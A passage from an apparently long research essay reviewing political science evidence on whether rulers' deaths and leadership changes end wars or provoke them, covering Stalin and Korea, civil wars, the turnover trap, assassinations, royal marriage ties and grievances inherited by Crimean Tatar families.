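Slantchev, a political scientist who reviewed Stanley's book, doubts that Stalin's death mattered so much. If the war was ruinous for China, it isn't clear how Stalin could have forced Mao to continue. Withdrawing military aid would have been a weak threat against an ally who wanted to stop fighting. Slantchev offers a simpler explanation, though only as a possibility. Mao fought on for his own domestic reasons, and Stalin encouraged him while it was safe, until Eisenhower's readiness to widen the war made both governments reconsider. In this account, Stalin's death helped mainly by persuading the Americans that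 the change was genuine.

Chinese conduct in 1952 gives the story some support. Stalin told Zhou in September that he agreed with Mao about the Mexican proposal, so Mao was also taking the hard line. In a report to Mao the same month, Zhou (1952) described how he and the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, had tried to persuade Kim to keep fighting. Weathersby sees signs that Mao had grown weary of the casualties by the end of the year, but admits the evidence on China is less definitive.

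The Soviet decision of 19 March, by contrast, suggests that Moscow now wanted something different, not that it had learned something new about the enemy. Stalin's successors wrote to Mao and Kim that they saw American conduct just as they had before, and they changed the policy anyway. But they wrote to persuade, so they might have concealed a fear of escalation, and their letter did describe the United States as ready to broaden the war.

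Barnes notes that the Communist side had already made its main concessions before Eisenhower's administration made its nuclear threats in May, and that the threats were at most implicit. One was a hint to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, which India's government denied passing on to China. The timing counts against the later claim by Eisenhower's officials that the threats had forced the Communists to settle.

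Barnes gives more credit to an Indian resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1952. It proposed that a commission of neutral states take custody of the prisoners after a ceasefire. Truman's government had fought the plan for weeks. It supported the plan only when the Soviet Union denounced it, because it believed the Communists would never accept it. The terms both sides accepted in 1953 were almost identical to the Indian plan. The Soviet government itself noted in its letters of 19 March that one of its proposals agreed with the Indian draft.

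Stalin's death probably affected when the Korean War ended more than the terms on which it ended. The settlement had been drafted for three months, and Eisenhower had been in office for six weeks, before there was any progress. Nobody knows how long the war would have lasted if Stalin had lived. China had its own reasons to stop, but it fought on for several months after he died, partly in the hope of a better deal.

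### Which wars end when the leader changes

The Korean War is useful to researchers because it did not cause Stalin's death. Most wartime changes of leader are harder to interpret because the war may have led to them. Slantchev gives the example of Winston Churchill, who became prime minister in May 1940 because the previous government's policies had failed. When a country replaces its leader to end a war, the new leader may only be carrying out a decision that others had already made.

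Quiroz Flores (2012) tried to deal with this problem in *A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change*. Earlier studies had assumed that changes of leader were exogenous, meaning they came from outside the process that ends wars. Quiroz Flores tested this assumption with a model that simultaneously estimates the chance of a war ending and the chance of a leader leaving.

Whether a change of leader helps end a war depends on how many supporters a leader needs. A change never made a war more likely to end where leaders need a large coalition, as in democracies, and never made it less likely where they need only a small one. New leaders are therefore more likely to end wars in autocracies than in democracies. McGillivray and Smith found a similar pattern in trade, where turnover mattered most in small-coalition states.

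One explanation is that a dictator's war depends more on the dictator. An elected leader needs a policy that millions of people can accept, and the next elected leader has to satisfy many of the same people, so the voters may have to change their minds before the war can end. But this explanation fits less well with the United States in 1953, when having a new president who shared no blame for the Korean War seems to have helped end it.

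Other evidence suggests that turnover in democracies does help start talks. In 221 conflicts between states from 1945 to 2000, negotiation and mediation were more likely to begin when at least one country had a new leader, and the link was stronger in democracies. The findings are compatible, because governments can negotiate without ending a war, as they did for two years in Korea.

Quiroz Flores also found that a new leader has less effect the longer a war has gone on, and that wars become less likely to end the longer they last. Perhaps most wars that a change of leader can end are over early, and those that continue have deeper causes. Or supporters may come to expect the war to continue whoever is in charge. Either way, the finding gives less reason to hope that a ruler's death will eventually end the most persistent wars. Stalin's case matches the result on autocracies but fits the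 result on duration less well, since he died 32 months into the Korean War.

### Civil wars need a successor whom both sides can trust

Rebel leaders can gamble for resurrection too. In *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, Prorok (2013) studied the leaders of both sides in a random sample of civil wars from 1980 to 2010. Culpable leaders were less likely to make concessions, and wars were less likely to end while they were in charge. Their wars also ended more often in total defeat or major victory, as we would expect if they kept gambling.

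Prorok's main case is Angola, where Jonas Savimbi led the rebel movement UNITA through three failed attempts at peace between 1989 and 1994. Prorok argues that Savimbi feared punishment from both his own movement and the government if he settled. Government troops killed him on 22 February 2002, and his successors signed a memorandum ending the war on 4 April. But UNITA already had little prospect of victory when he died, which also helps to explain how the army caught him. His death and the peace may both have followed from the rebels' defeat.

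A civil war poses a commitment problem that most wars between states do not. The rebels usually have to give up their weapons afterwards and live under the government they were fighting, so they need to know that its army and officials will honour the deal. An outsider who has just taken power may be unable to promise that.

In *Changing horses in midstream*, Ryckman and Braithwaite (2020) find that a change of government leader can lead to negotiations and a settlement, but only if the new leader comes from inside the existing regime. Bringing in outsiders risks prolonging the war. Studies of wars between states had stressed the opposite, that the most helpful new leaders are outsiders with a different coalition behind them.

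Their result is hard to reconcile with Croco's definition of culpability, because a regime insider normally has political ties to the leader who fought the war. Prorok's more flexible definition depends on whether followers and opponents hold a leader responsible, so an insider can escape blame if those groups blame the old leader personally.

Lieberfeld (2016), in *Leadership Change and Negotiation Initiatives in Intractable Civil Conflicts*, compares five governments that reached political agreements with opponents they had refused to recognise for at least ten years. The conflicts were in South Africa, Mozambique, Israel and Palestine, Northern Ireland, and Aceh in Indonesia. Lieberfeld argues that new government leadership was decisive, and found no contrary case among civil wars that ended between 1985 and 2005. A change of rebel leader was not necessary, because rebels usually want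 recognition and governments withhold it.

South Africa shows how much a change of person can matter. P. W. Botha, who was president until August 1989, rejected majority rule and saw the African National Congress (ANC) as an instrument of the communists. F. W. de Klerk legalised it within six months of succeeding him. De Klerk expected demography and economics to weaken his party's position, so he wanted to negotiate while it was still strong. Botha had faced much the same pressures but never changed his mind. He campaigned against de Klerk's reforms in 1992 and was still calling for separate black "homelands" at the end of his life in 2006.

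Events abroad may also help explain why de Klerk settled. Communist governments collapsed across eastern Europe a few months after Botha left, and de Klerk said this influenced him. Lieberfeld answers that Soviet withdrawal from southern Africa was already well advanced under Botha. This comparison also makes Botha look more rigid than he was. His officials had held secret talks with the imprisoned ANC leader Nelson Mandela for years, and Botha himself met Mandela in July 1989. Botha's departure was also partly a result of the wish to settle, since senior ministers wanted him out because they thought he stood in the way of a solution.

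Mozambique comes closer to a test of what a ruler's death does. President Samora Machel offered the rebel movement RENAMO an amnesty but refused to share power. After he died in a plane crash in October 1986, the ruling party chose Joaquim Chissano, its long-serving foreign minister, over more doctrinaire candidates. The war still lasted until 1992. In those six years the government lost Soviet support, the rebels lost South African support and a drought made the country dependent on Western aid. Machel's death may have been necessary for the peace, but it was not enough.

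De Klerk and Chissano were both insiders, which is consistent with Ryckman and Braithwaite. However, Lieberfeld chose cases that ended in agreement. These cases may be evidence that governments rarely reverse such a policy without a new leader, but they can't be used to estimate how often a new leader reverses it. Many governments have changed leaders during a civil war and kept fighting.

In African civil wars, a change of leader was rarely followed soon by a peace agreement. In 57 of these wars between 1975 and 2007, governments changed leader 59 times and rebel groups 39 times. Five peace agreements followed within six months of a change of government leader, and none within six months of a change of rebel leader. Of the 90 agreements in those wars, only 11 came within 18 months of any change of leader.

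New rebel leaders may have good reason to harden their position. They often lack the legitimacy and resources that come with a state, so compromise could split the movement or drive fighters to a rival group. Some rebel leaders also profit from diamonds or other resources that the war lets them control, and their successors will want the same income.

There are too few cases to show that hardening happens. Agreements came in clusters, and only 32 of 322 years of fighting contained an agreement or a ceasefire. At that rate, about two would fall within six months of the 39 changes of leader by chance, and the chance of none would be roughly one in seven. The count of zero is also odd, because UNITA signed its memorandum six weeks after Savimbi died. Presumably the count treats that document as a ceasefire or as an extension of an earlier agreement. The safest conclusion is that a new rebel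 leader seldom brings a quick peace.

### How long rivalries end

Two states can also remain rivals for decades between wars, or without ever fighting one. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* linked the end of such rivalries to changes in the groups that support a leader. Its explanation is that some groups, such as an industry that sells arms, gain from a rivalry while others lose from it, so a leader with different supporters may have less reason to continue it.

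Saunders (2023), in *A certain gamble*, examined rivalries from 1919 to 2010 and found that neither a change of supporting coalition nor irregular turnover, such as a coup, had an effect on whether they ended. Only reform of a state's governing institutions made an end more likely, whether the reform led towards democracy, towards autocracy or in neither direction.

In the first account, a government keeps up a rivalry because its supporters want it to. Saunders thinks the other side's doubts are a bigger obstacle to cooperation. A new leader may offer concessions, but the rival cannot tell whether they are sincere or whether the next leader will withdraw them. New institutions ease what Fearon calls a commitment problem. They change which policies a leader can choose and are hard to undo, so the rival can risk cooperating.

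The two studies also separate the causes differently. Revolutions and constitutional upheavals often bring in new supporters and new institutions together. Suppose a rivalry normally has a 2% chance of ending in a given year, institutional reform raises this to 8%, and a new coalition of supporters has no effect of its own. If 40 out of 100 coalition changes come with a reform, rivalries will end after 4.4% of them. A researcher who ignored the reforms would conclude that new coalitions more than double the chance of peace.

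The 2018 study estimated a separate effect for changes of regime, but Saunders also counts reforms that make a state neither more democratic nor more autocratic. If the earlier measure missed half the reforms in this example, rivalries would still end after 3.5% of the remaining coalition changes, well above the normal 2%. This could explain the disagreement, though the studies' different definitions of a rivalry could also contribute.

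Saunders's approach also has a problem, because a new coalition may bring about the reform. Comparing only cases with the same institutions would then hide part of the coalition's effect, much as a study of exercise would miss some of its benefits if it compared only people of the same weight. Both findings could be correct if new supporters usually end a rivalry by changing the institutions first.

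If Saunders is right, the ordinary death of a ruler does little to settle a long rivalry. The heir usually governs through the same institutions, and the other side has no more reason than before to believe a friendly policy will last.

A rival who waits to see whether a new leader's offer of peace is sincere may also cause that leader to lose office. Colaresi studied leaders of rival states between 1950 and 1990 and found that those who offered cooperation and got nothing in return were more likely to lose office than those who took a harder line. Suppose that a leader normally has a 10% chance of losing office in a year, which falls to 5% if the rival returns an offer of cooperation and rises to 25% if it does not. Making the offer lowers the leader's chance of losing office only if the rival is more than 75% likely to return it.

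Leaders who were already weak may have been more willing to try a dramatic offer, and if so, some would have fallen anyway. But if Colaresi is right, turnover sometimes keeps rivalries alive by removing the leaders who tried to end them. A successor who saw this happen has good reason not to make the same attempt.

### The pact that Colombia's old enemies made

Colombia's power-sharing pact of 1957 is hard to reconcile with the view that peace needs new leaders. Fighting between the Liberal and Conservative parties had killed perhaps 200,000 people since the late 1940s. Laureano Gómez, the Conservative president from 1950, was one of the men Liberals blamed most. Yet Gómez agreed with the Liberal leader Alberto Lleras Camargo that the parties would govern together. The two men met in Spain, where they signed a first declaration at Benidorm in July 1956 and a fuller pact at Sitges a year later.

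Colombian voters approved an equal division of government posts between two parties in December 1957, and the parties soon added a rule that they would alternate in the presidency. Colombia then had four presidents between 1958 and 1974, two from each party. Armed groups outside the two parties had no share in the arrangement, and some later became guerrilla movements.

Gómez settled, although a culpable leader should have held out for victory, because his incentives had changed. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla had overthrown him in 1953 and driven him into exile, so he had already suffered the punishment that culpable leaders gamble to avoid. With the army in power, fighting the Liberals offered him almost no hope of recovery, and a deal with them offered a way back. In the terms used earlier, *q* had fallen close to zero and *s* had risen.

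The Liberal side is a weaker counterexample to Croco's theory, because Lleras Camargo was closer to the blameless successor it describes. He had spent much of the worst period in Washington, as head of the Organization of American States, and took over the party leadership only in 1956. Gómez had a different advantage, since his followers could hardly accuse him of being soft on Liberals. They did not punish him for the pact, and his wing won most of the Conservative seats in the congressional elections of March 1958.

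## When a change of ruler brings conflict instead

Gómez and Lleras Camargo had been opponents for about twenty years when they met in Spain, so each had a fair idea of what the other would accept. A government whose rival has a new leader lacks that knowledge. It may make threats to find out, or it may attack before the new leader can reopen an old bargain. Scott Wolford, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has modelled several of these dangers.

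### Testing a newcomer

The turnover trap is the higher risk of conflict after a new leader takes office, because rivals test the newcomer and the newcomer has reason to bluff. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford, 2007) models this risk with three assumptions. Successive leaders of a state may differ in resolve, their willingness to bear the costs of a war. Only the leader knows how resolute he or she is. A leader's chance of losing office depends on how the bargaining goes and how any conflict turns out.

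The earlier example with a prize of 100 shows why a rival would test a newcomer. Each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting takes 10 from the rival whether it wins or loses. Suppose fighting takes 10 from a resolute newcomer and 30 from an irresolute one. War is then worth 40 to a resolute newcomer and 20 to an irresolute one. If the rival offers 40, either kind will accept and the rival keeps 60. If it offers 20, only an irresolute newcomer will accept. Let *w* be the chance that the newcomer is irresolute. The low offer brings the rival 80 with probability *w* and a war worth 40 otherwise, which averages 40 + 40*w*. This is more than 60 when *w* is above one half. A rival who thinks the newcomer is probably irresolute will therefore make the low offer, and there will be a war if the newcomer is in fact resolute.

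The newcomer has a reason to bluff if the two sides expect another crisis. An irresolute leader who accepts 20 this year reveals weakness and will get only 20 next year. Refusing and fighting also brings 20 this year, but if the rival takes the refusal as a sign of resolve, it will offer 40 next year. If next year's gains count for 0.9 as much as this year's, refusing is worth 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 56. Accepting is worth this year's offer plus 0.9 × 20 = 18, so an irresolute leader now holds out for at least 38. With two more crises ahead, the figure rises to 54, because a leader who expects to stay longer gains more from a reputation for resolve.

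Amanda Licht, who has worked with Wolford on the problem, explains in Binghamton University's *Turnover test* how two leaders can be drawn into a real conflict that both would prefer to avoid. The rival is tempted by the concessions a weak newcomer might make, and the newcomer is afraid of having to make them.

The trap needs a leader whom rivals don't know and whom they expect to last. Wolford, Licht and Cathy Xuanxuan Wu used this point in *Same as the Old Boss?* to predict which successions are dangerous:

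| New leader | What rivals know about the leader's aims | Expected time in office | Trap likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat from the predecessor's coalition | A good deal | Secure for a term | No |
| Democrat from the opposition | Little | Secure for a term | Yes |
| Autocrat who inherits the predecessor's coalition | Little | Long | Yes |
| Autocrat who brings in a new coalition | Little | Uncertain | No |

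An autocrat's heir is hard to predict because few people at home can constrain what the heir does. An autocrat who has just overthrown a government is also hard to predict, but has enemies at home to deal with first, and rivals may not bother to test a leader who could be gone within a year.

Wu, Licht and Wolford tested these predictions on pairs of rival states from 1918 to 2007. Disputes were less likely to escalate the longer a leader had been in office, but only for the two types they had predicted would be dangerous. Ratner adds in *The Leftovers* that democratic turnover was somewhat less dangerous overall than autocratic turnover, and that wars are fairly rare even when new leaders make or receive threats.

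The risk could also fall over time if aggressive leaders tend to lose office early, because those who remain would be calmer on average even if nobody had learned anything about anyone else. But this would probably produce a decline among other types of leader too, so the contrast between types is the best evidence for the trap.

The individual examples are weaker. Bashar al-Assad, one of the article's autocratic heirs, inherited power in Syria from his father in 2000, but his main war began eleven years later and was against Syrian rebels. The threats that Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un exchanged in 2017 fit better, because Trump had recently taken office and came from a different party than his predecessor. The two men met in Singapore the following year.

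The trap also depends on foreign governments judging the leader separately from the state. If they assume that a new president will behave as the last one did, the newcomer has less need to establish a reputation. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, treat whether governments judge leaders separately as an open question that earlier research often left unclear. They add that the evidence is hard to see because leaders who would be badly hurt by losing their reputation act to keep it.

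Conflict over succession does not require uncertainty. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), which draws on evidence from ancient China, proposes that new leaders are initially constrained at home, however strong they are in absolute terms. A rival who knew this could attack a new leader without testing them first. The same constraints could keep the new leader from starting a war.

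Chinese rulers of the period saw a ruler's death as an opportunity. Duke Wen of Jin died in 628 BC, and his ally the Duke of Qin soon sent an army past Jin to attack a smaller state. Jin's new duke, still in mourning, ambushed and destroyed the army on its way home, and the former allies fought on and off for decades. But custom opposed exploiting a ruler's death. In 554 BC a Jin commander who had invaded Qi turned back on hearing that its ruler had died, and an early chronicle, the *Zuo Zhuan*, commends him for it.

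### Settlements that a successor can reopen

The turnover trap is dangerous because the new leader is unknown, but a successor whom everyone knows well can also cause a war, even before taking office. *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (Wolford 2012) assumes that successors can renegotiate the settlements they inherit and that leaders who concede too much may lose their jobs. A foreign state then has to consider who would come next, and the result depends on how resolute that successor is.

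If the successor would be about as resolute as the incumbent, the foreign state has no reason to concede more to keep the incumbent in power. The incumbent may demand more anyway. In the example, the foreign state would rather fight than concede more than 60. If supporters would remove any leader who got less than 65, the incumbent will demand 65 and there will be a war.

A resolute successor improves the incumbent's bargaining position. Suppose the incumbent would accept 20, the successor would insist on 40, and conceding 28 instead of 20 would lower the incumbent's chance of losing power from 60% to 10%. The foreign state then gives up 8 more this year, but its chance of saving 20 next year rises by 50 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9 today. Because 9 exceeds 8, it will concede the extra amount even though the incumbent had no power to demand it.

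The incumbent is at risk of attack if the successor would be irresolute. In this case, the incumbent insists on 40 and the successor would accept 20. If the foreign state attacks, it gets 40 this year instead of 60, a loss of 20. If the war is certain to topple the incumbent, the foreign state then gains 20 a year from dealing with the successor. One year of that gain is worth 18 today and two years are worth 34, so an attack is worthwhile if the successor is likely to last at least two years.

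The Treaty of Troyes of May 1420 shows how much can depend on who dies first. Charles VI of France, who had had bouts of insanity for decades, accepted Henry V of England as his heir, and as regent until Charles died. Henry married Charles's daughter. The treaty disinherited Charles's son, the dauphin, whose followers had murdered the Duke of Burgundy eight months before. Charles was 51 and Henry was 33, so Henry could expect to inherit.

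Henry died first, on 31 August 1422, and Charles died on 21 October. Under the treaty the French crown passed to Henry's ten-month-old son, but the dauphin also claimed it, as Charles VII. The infant's uncle, the Duke of Bedford, held northern France for several years, but Burgundy abandoned the English in 1435, and by 1453 they had lost everything in France except Calais.

The war was already under way when the two kings died. The dauphin's supporters had never accepted the treaty, and Henry caught his last illness while campaigning against them. The deaths changed the choice facing the French who had gone along with the treaty. They had been obeying their own king, with a formidable soldier as his regent, and now had to choose between a foreign baby and a Frenchman of nineteen. The treaty was real on Grotius's test, since it provided for heirs, but this did not make it attractive to them.

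The succession also made compromise harder on the English side. Henry V could have traded the French crown for territory if the war had gone badly, but his son's guardians had much less authority to give up a crown that belonged to a child. We can't know how Henry would have fared if he had lived, because much of France south of the Loire was still loyal to the dauphin and conquering it would have taken years.

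### Attacking before a hawk takes over

A foreign state may also attack a peaceful leader to avoid dealing with the next one. In *Wars of Succession* (2018), Wolford models leaders who differ in their odds of winning a war, where a hawk is more likely than a dove to beat the same opponent. A decisive enough war can also produce a settlement that the loser's next leader cannot reopen.

Suppose a country has a 50% chance of winning a war under the dove and 70% under the hawk, who will take over next year. Each side loses 10 by fighting. The foreign state can get at most 60 peacefully from the dove, but only 40 from the hawk. If it attacks the dove, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40 this year. After that, it has an even chance of keeping the entire prize for good, which is worth 50 a year on average, or 10 more than it would get from the hawk.

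If each year counts for 0.9 of the year before, an extra 10 every year from next year onwards is worth 90 today. The dove would have to hand over 40 + 90 = 130 this year to match the value of an attack, but that is more than there is to give. The foreign state therefore attacks even though it knows the dove wants peace. This is a commitment problem, because the dove cannot promise anything on the hawk's behalf.

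If the war's result would last only five years, a payment of about 77 would be enough to prevent it. But a dove who gave away that much might lose office at once and bring the hawk to power early.

The prospect of a hawkish successor therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In the 2012 model, the foreign state makes concessions to keep the hawk from taking over, while in the 2018 model it attacks because war can settle the dispute before the hawk takes power. Whether the foreign state makes concessions or attacks depends partly on how decisive a war would be.

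Some evidence suggests that governments worry more about a rival's new leader being hawkish than about the leader being unfamiliar. Among rivals since 1945, elected leaders who were to the right of their predecessors faced a high risk of being the target of a military dispute at first, and the risk then fell. Other new leaders showed no such pattern. However, a left-right scale is a rough measure of hawkishness and a poor guide to whether a leader would win more wars.

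### Waiting for a rival to go

Robert Schub's *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* (2020), which The World summarised for general readers, argues that the prospect of a succession can also make a state more patient. A state must spend money on arms to deter a dangerous rival, and if it has to spend enough, fighting may look cheaper. But much of that spending depends on who governs the rival, and because that ruler will eventually leave, the state may choose to wait.

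Suppose a state gets 50 a year under a settlement and spends 15 of it on arms, which leaves 35. A war would be worth 40 a year after its costs, so the state should fight if nothing is going to change. Now suppose the rival has a one-in-five chance of getting a milder leader by next year, who would stay for good and allow the state to cut its arms spending to 5. Peace would then be worth 45 a year, 5 more than war. Waiting a year loses the state 5, the difference between war and the current peace. At the same discount factor of 0.9, the chance of a milder leader is worth 0.2 × 5 × 9 = 9 today, so the state should wait. Waiting is better whenever that chance is above one in nine.

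The risk of a worse successor does not remove the reason to wait, because the state can still fight next year. PoliSciData's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace* notes that the prospect of turnover can preserve peace even when the cost of deterrence is not expected to fall. In the example, suppose a harsher successor who raises the arms bill to 25 is as likely as a milder one who cuts it to 5. The state would still gain by waiting, since it could go to war with the harsher ruler and enjoy the savings under the milder one.

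Schub tested the argument with data on military spending, leader turnover and the start of wars among rivals. Where a rival spent heavily on its military, the yearly risk of being attacked was about 2 percentage points lower after two changes of leader in the previous ten years than after none. That is a large drop for a rare event. If the yearly risk fell from 3% to 1%, for example, the chance of ten years without an attack would rise from 74% to 90%. Where military spending was low, turnover made no measurable difference.

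Waiting may not explain all of this difference. States that often change leaders may also differ from states ruled by one person in other ways, such as how threatening they seem. But that would not easily explain why the difference appears only where the rival is heavily armed.

Schub and Wolford disagree about what a state loses by putting off a war. In Schub's argument it loses little, because it can still fight later. In *Wars of Succession*, fighting later is a worse option if a hawk takes over the rival state, so a state that waits may regret it. A government has reason to wait when it doesn't know who will lead its rival next, and reason to attack when it sees a capable hawk about to take office there. This also matters for the idea that mortality preserves settlements, because peace here depends on the hope that a rival leader will soon be gone. States locked into an expensive peace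 are more likely to attack an adversary whose leader seems likely to stay.

### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Wars can also cause successions, which is a problem for most of this evidence. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) avoids this by comparing assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed.

Assassins tend to strike in troubled times, so comparing the years after an assassination with ordinary years would be misleading. But once somebody has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies is often a matter of chance. In November 1939 a bomb killed eight people in a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. Researchers can therefore use the countries where an attempt failed to estimate roughly what would have happened in the others if the leader had survived.

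Jones and Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. The effect of a leader's death on conflict depended on how much fighting was already going on. If the country was in an intense war, the death made the war 25 percentage points less likely to continue, although the evidence for this is weak. If the country was in a moderate conflict, the death made the conflict 33 percentage points more likely to intensify. There was no detectable effect on the start of new wars.

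The findings on existing conflicts resemble McGillivray and Smith's finding on trade that a change of leader tended to improve bad relations and damage good ones. A successor who inherits an intense war can't escalate it much further but can stop fighting. In a moderate conflict, the successor can either escalate or de-escalate, and both sides may want to show resolve.

These effects must rest on few cases, since few of the 59 leaders died while their countries were in any one kind of conflict. If twelve had died during moderate conflicts, a 33-point effect would mean four conflicts took a different course. An effect on new wars could also have gone undetected. If a country normally has a 2% risk of entering a war in a given year and an assassination tripled that risk, 59 deaths would produce only two or three extra wars, which would be hard to tell from chance.

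An assassination may also worsen a conflict more than a natural death would, because supporters may want revenge and the killers may belong to the other side. Many moderate conflicts are civil wars or insurgencies, where both are especially likely. The 33-point rise therefore probably overstates the danger of an ordinary death. Failed attempts could also distort the comparison. If a leader who survives one responds with a crackdown that ends a rebellion, successful assassinations will look more harmful than they were.

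Jones and Olken's other main finding is that when assassins killed an autocrat, the country tended to move towards democracy, and the change lasted. If Saunders is right that reform of governing institutions ends rivalries, some of these deaths may have helped to end a rivalry years later. This effect would not show up in a comparison of only the fighting soon afterwards.

### Deaths that cut family ties

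In earlier centuries, a royal death could start a war by removing someone who connected two rulers. European dynasties often arranged marriages to end or prevent conflict. In 1516, the Dutch scholar Erasmus doubted that such marriages could secure lasting peace, because the bond would break as soon as either spouse died. Benzell and Cooke (2021) tested his point in *A Network of Thrones*, which studied Europe's Christian monarchies between 1495 and 1918.

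In Benzell and Cooke's data, monarchs with closer living family ties were no less likely to fight each other. But dynasties chose their marriages, and if rulers married their children into the families they were most likely to fight, this could hide the ties' effect. Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at what happened when a relative who linked two rulers died of a cause unrelated to politics, such as illness or childbirth.

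In the working-paper version of the study, Benzell and Cooke (2018) describe a family network in which each link joins a living parent and child, two siblings or a married couple. The distance between two rulers is the smallest number of links between them. If one king's son is married to another king's daughter, the distance is three, from the first king to his son, to the son's wife, to her father. When the son or daughter dies, the kings may be connected only by a longer route or not at all.

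Such deaths left rulers less connected and more likely to be at war for about a decade. The deaths of close relatives who did not link the two rulers had no such effect, so mourning or disruption at court can't explain it. *Family ties* (American Economic Association, 2021) estimates that losing a marriage tie of this kind, when it was the only connection, raised the yearly risk of war by 9.5 percentage points (9.2 in the working paper). On average, the pairs of monarchies were at war in only 4% of years.

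If a second connection of four links had remained, the estimated increase in risk would have been about a quarter as large, or a little over 2 points. In the working paper's main model, the effect of a family tie depends on one divided by the distance. Losing a three-link connection reduces this value from 1/3 to 0 if no other connection remains, but only to 1/4 if a four-link connection does.

A relative who links two rulers is also more likely than others to matter to an inheritance, so some of these deaths might have caused wars by opening a succession dispute. Shared ancestry seems to have carried that risk, since rulers with a common grandparent were at war about 2 percentage points more often than unrelated rulers, although the difference was not statistically significant. Edward III, for example, had a claim to France through his mother, which gave him a reason to go to war.

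Living relatives could help keep the peace. A daughter at a foreign court, for example, could pass on messages, spy for her father or serve as a kind of hostage. A ruler's death also left fewer channels of communication between courts. *Mapping Diplomatic Representation in Europe, 1648-1715* (2026) examines 63 successions between 1651 and 1712 and finds that the rate at which a state's diplomatic missions ended was 10.5 percentage points higher in the year of a succession or the year after than in ordinary years, even excluding successions that coincided with the start or end of a major war. New rulers may have preferred their own envoys, but replacing an experienced ambassador just as a rival is trying to judge the new king makes a misreading more likely.

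Family ties did not prevent the First World War. By the 1910s more than 95% of European monarchies had some living family connection. George V of Britain and Wilhelm II of Germany were both grandsons of Queen Victoria, and Nicholas II of Russia had married one of her granddaughters. Victoria had died in 1901, and Wilhelm complained as he signed the order to mobilise that "if my grandmother had been alive, she would never have allowed it." Benzell and Cooke estimate that growing kinship explains nearly half of the fall in European war after 1800. This is a bold claim, because much else changed in that century, and it ended with the most closely connected monarchs fighting the largest war in the data.

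### Which conflicts a ruler's death helps to settle

If changes of ruler doubled both the chance of a war ending and the chance of one starting, wars would be shorter and more frequent, but states would spend the same share of their time fighting. So evidence that successors find it easier to end wars they are not blamed for is not enough to show that rulers' deaths make the world more peaceful.

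A ruler's death is most likely to help end a war when the war is intense, is between states, and depends heavily on one autocrat. Stalin's death and Quiroz Flores's results on autocracies fit this pattern, and assassinations during intense wars give it weaker support. In civil wars, Ryckman and Braithwaite found that a new government leader can also help, but only one from inside the regime.

A succession is most dangerous when relations are tense but there is little or no fighting. Rivals may test the new ruler, and a moderate conflict may become intense. Heirs in autocracies seem doubly disadvantaged, since they may inherit the blame for an old war and still be unknown enough to invite a test. In democracies, an opposition victory can bring in a leader who is free of blame, but rivals are also most likely to test this kind of newcomer.

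This is a problem for the claim that death and turnover keep rivals at peace under settlements they dislike. The evidence that a new leader helps comes mostly from wars, but rivals under a settlement usually live in a tense peace, where a new leader often raises the risk of conflict. Rivals who were never replaced, including AI agents, would avoid that risk. The most direct support for the claim is Schub's finding that states tolerate an expensive peace when they expect the other side's leader to be replaced. That finding applies only where the rival is heavily armed.

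## How grudges fade across generations, and how they last

After a war, new generations take sixty or seventy years to replace the people who lived through it, which is too slow to surprise a rival as a new leader can. If this replacement also ended hostility, it would be a safer way out of an old quarrel than a ruler's death. If hostility does fade this way, states should become less likely to fight each other as the years pass, and a wrong should stop mattering once everyone who suffered it has died.

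### Why an old peace looks safer than a new one

The longer two states have been at peace, the less likely they are to start fighting again. Beck, Katz and Tucker (1997), in *Beyond Ordinary Logit*, studied 827 pairs of states from 1951 to 1985. Each pair was either geographically close or included a major power. The 20,990 observations each recorded whether a pair threatened or used force against each other in a given year. The number of years since a pair's last dispute strongly predicted the risk of another, even after the researchers accounted for democracy, trade, alliances, borders and the balance of power.

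Forgetting could explain this pattern, but so could hostile pairs dropping out of the comparison once they fight. Suppose half of all pairs are friendly and have a 1% risk of fighting each year, while the other half are hostile and have a 20% risk. The average risk at the start is 10.5%. After ten years, about 90% of the friendly pairs are still at peace, but only 11% of the hostile ones are. Friendly pairs now make up nearly nine in ten of those still at peace, so the average risk among them is 3%, even though no pair's own risk has changed.

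Researchers can adjust only for the differences between pairs that they can measure. The result on trade suggests that a count of peaceful years can stand in for other differences between pairs. An earlier analysis of the same data had found that trade made disputes less likely. When Beck and colleagues added the count, the estimated effect of trade shrank to about a fifth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect of democracy hardly changed.

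The data also counted each year of a continuing dispute as a new dispute, so a three-year confrontation looks like one dispute followed by two immediate relapses. This exaggerates the danger just after a conflict. Peace can also become more secure for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, peacekeepers or a demilitarised zone may keep the armies apart while the two governments get used to dealing with each other.

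So the decline in risk is poor evidence that grudges fade. A better test is whether a wrong still affects what people do when they never suffered it themselves.

### Grievances that families hand down

In May 1944 the Soviet authorities deported the Crimean Tatars, a Muslim people, from their homeland to Central Asia and other remote regions. Euromaidan Press' *Take food for three days. Then you’ll come back* (2026) puts the number deported at up to 200,000 in two days. A year later, the army exiled its demobilised Crimean Tatar soldiers too. Many deportees died on the journey or soon afterwards, and most survivors could not go home until around 1990.

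In 2014, Lupu and Peisakhin surveyed three generations of about 300 Crimean Tatar families (*The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations*, 2017). They compared families that had lost more relatives through the 1944 Soviet deportation with those that had lost fewer. The authorities had deported everyone, and hunger and disease killed people whatever their politics, so the families that lost more had probably not been much more anti-Soviet beforehand. Descendants of those who suffered more identified more strongly with the Crimean Tatars, were more hostile to Russia and took more part in politics, but were no more inclined to religious radicalism.

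In an article for general readers, Lupu writes that these identities form in the family, sometimes through talking directly about what happened, and persist across three generations. Konopacki and Swierblewski (2025), in *Trauma The Deportations of the Crimean Tatars*, reach a similar conclusion from the testimony of deportees and their descendants, though people who testify may remember more than most.

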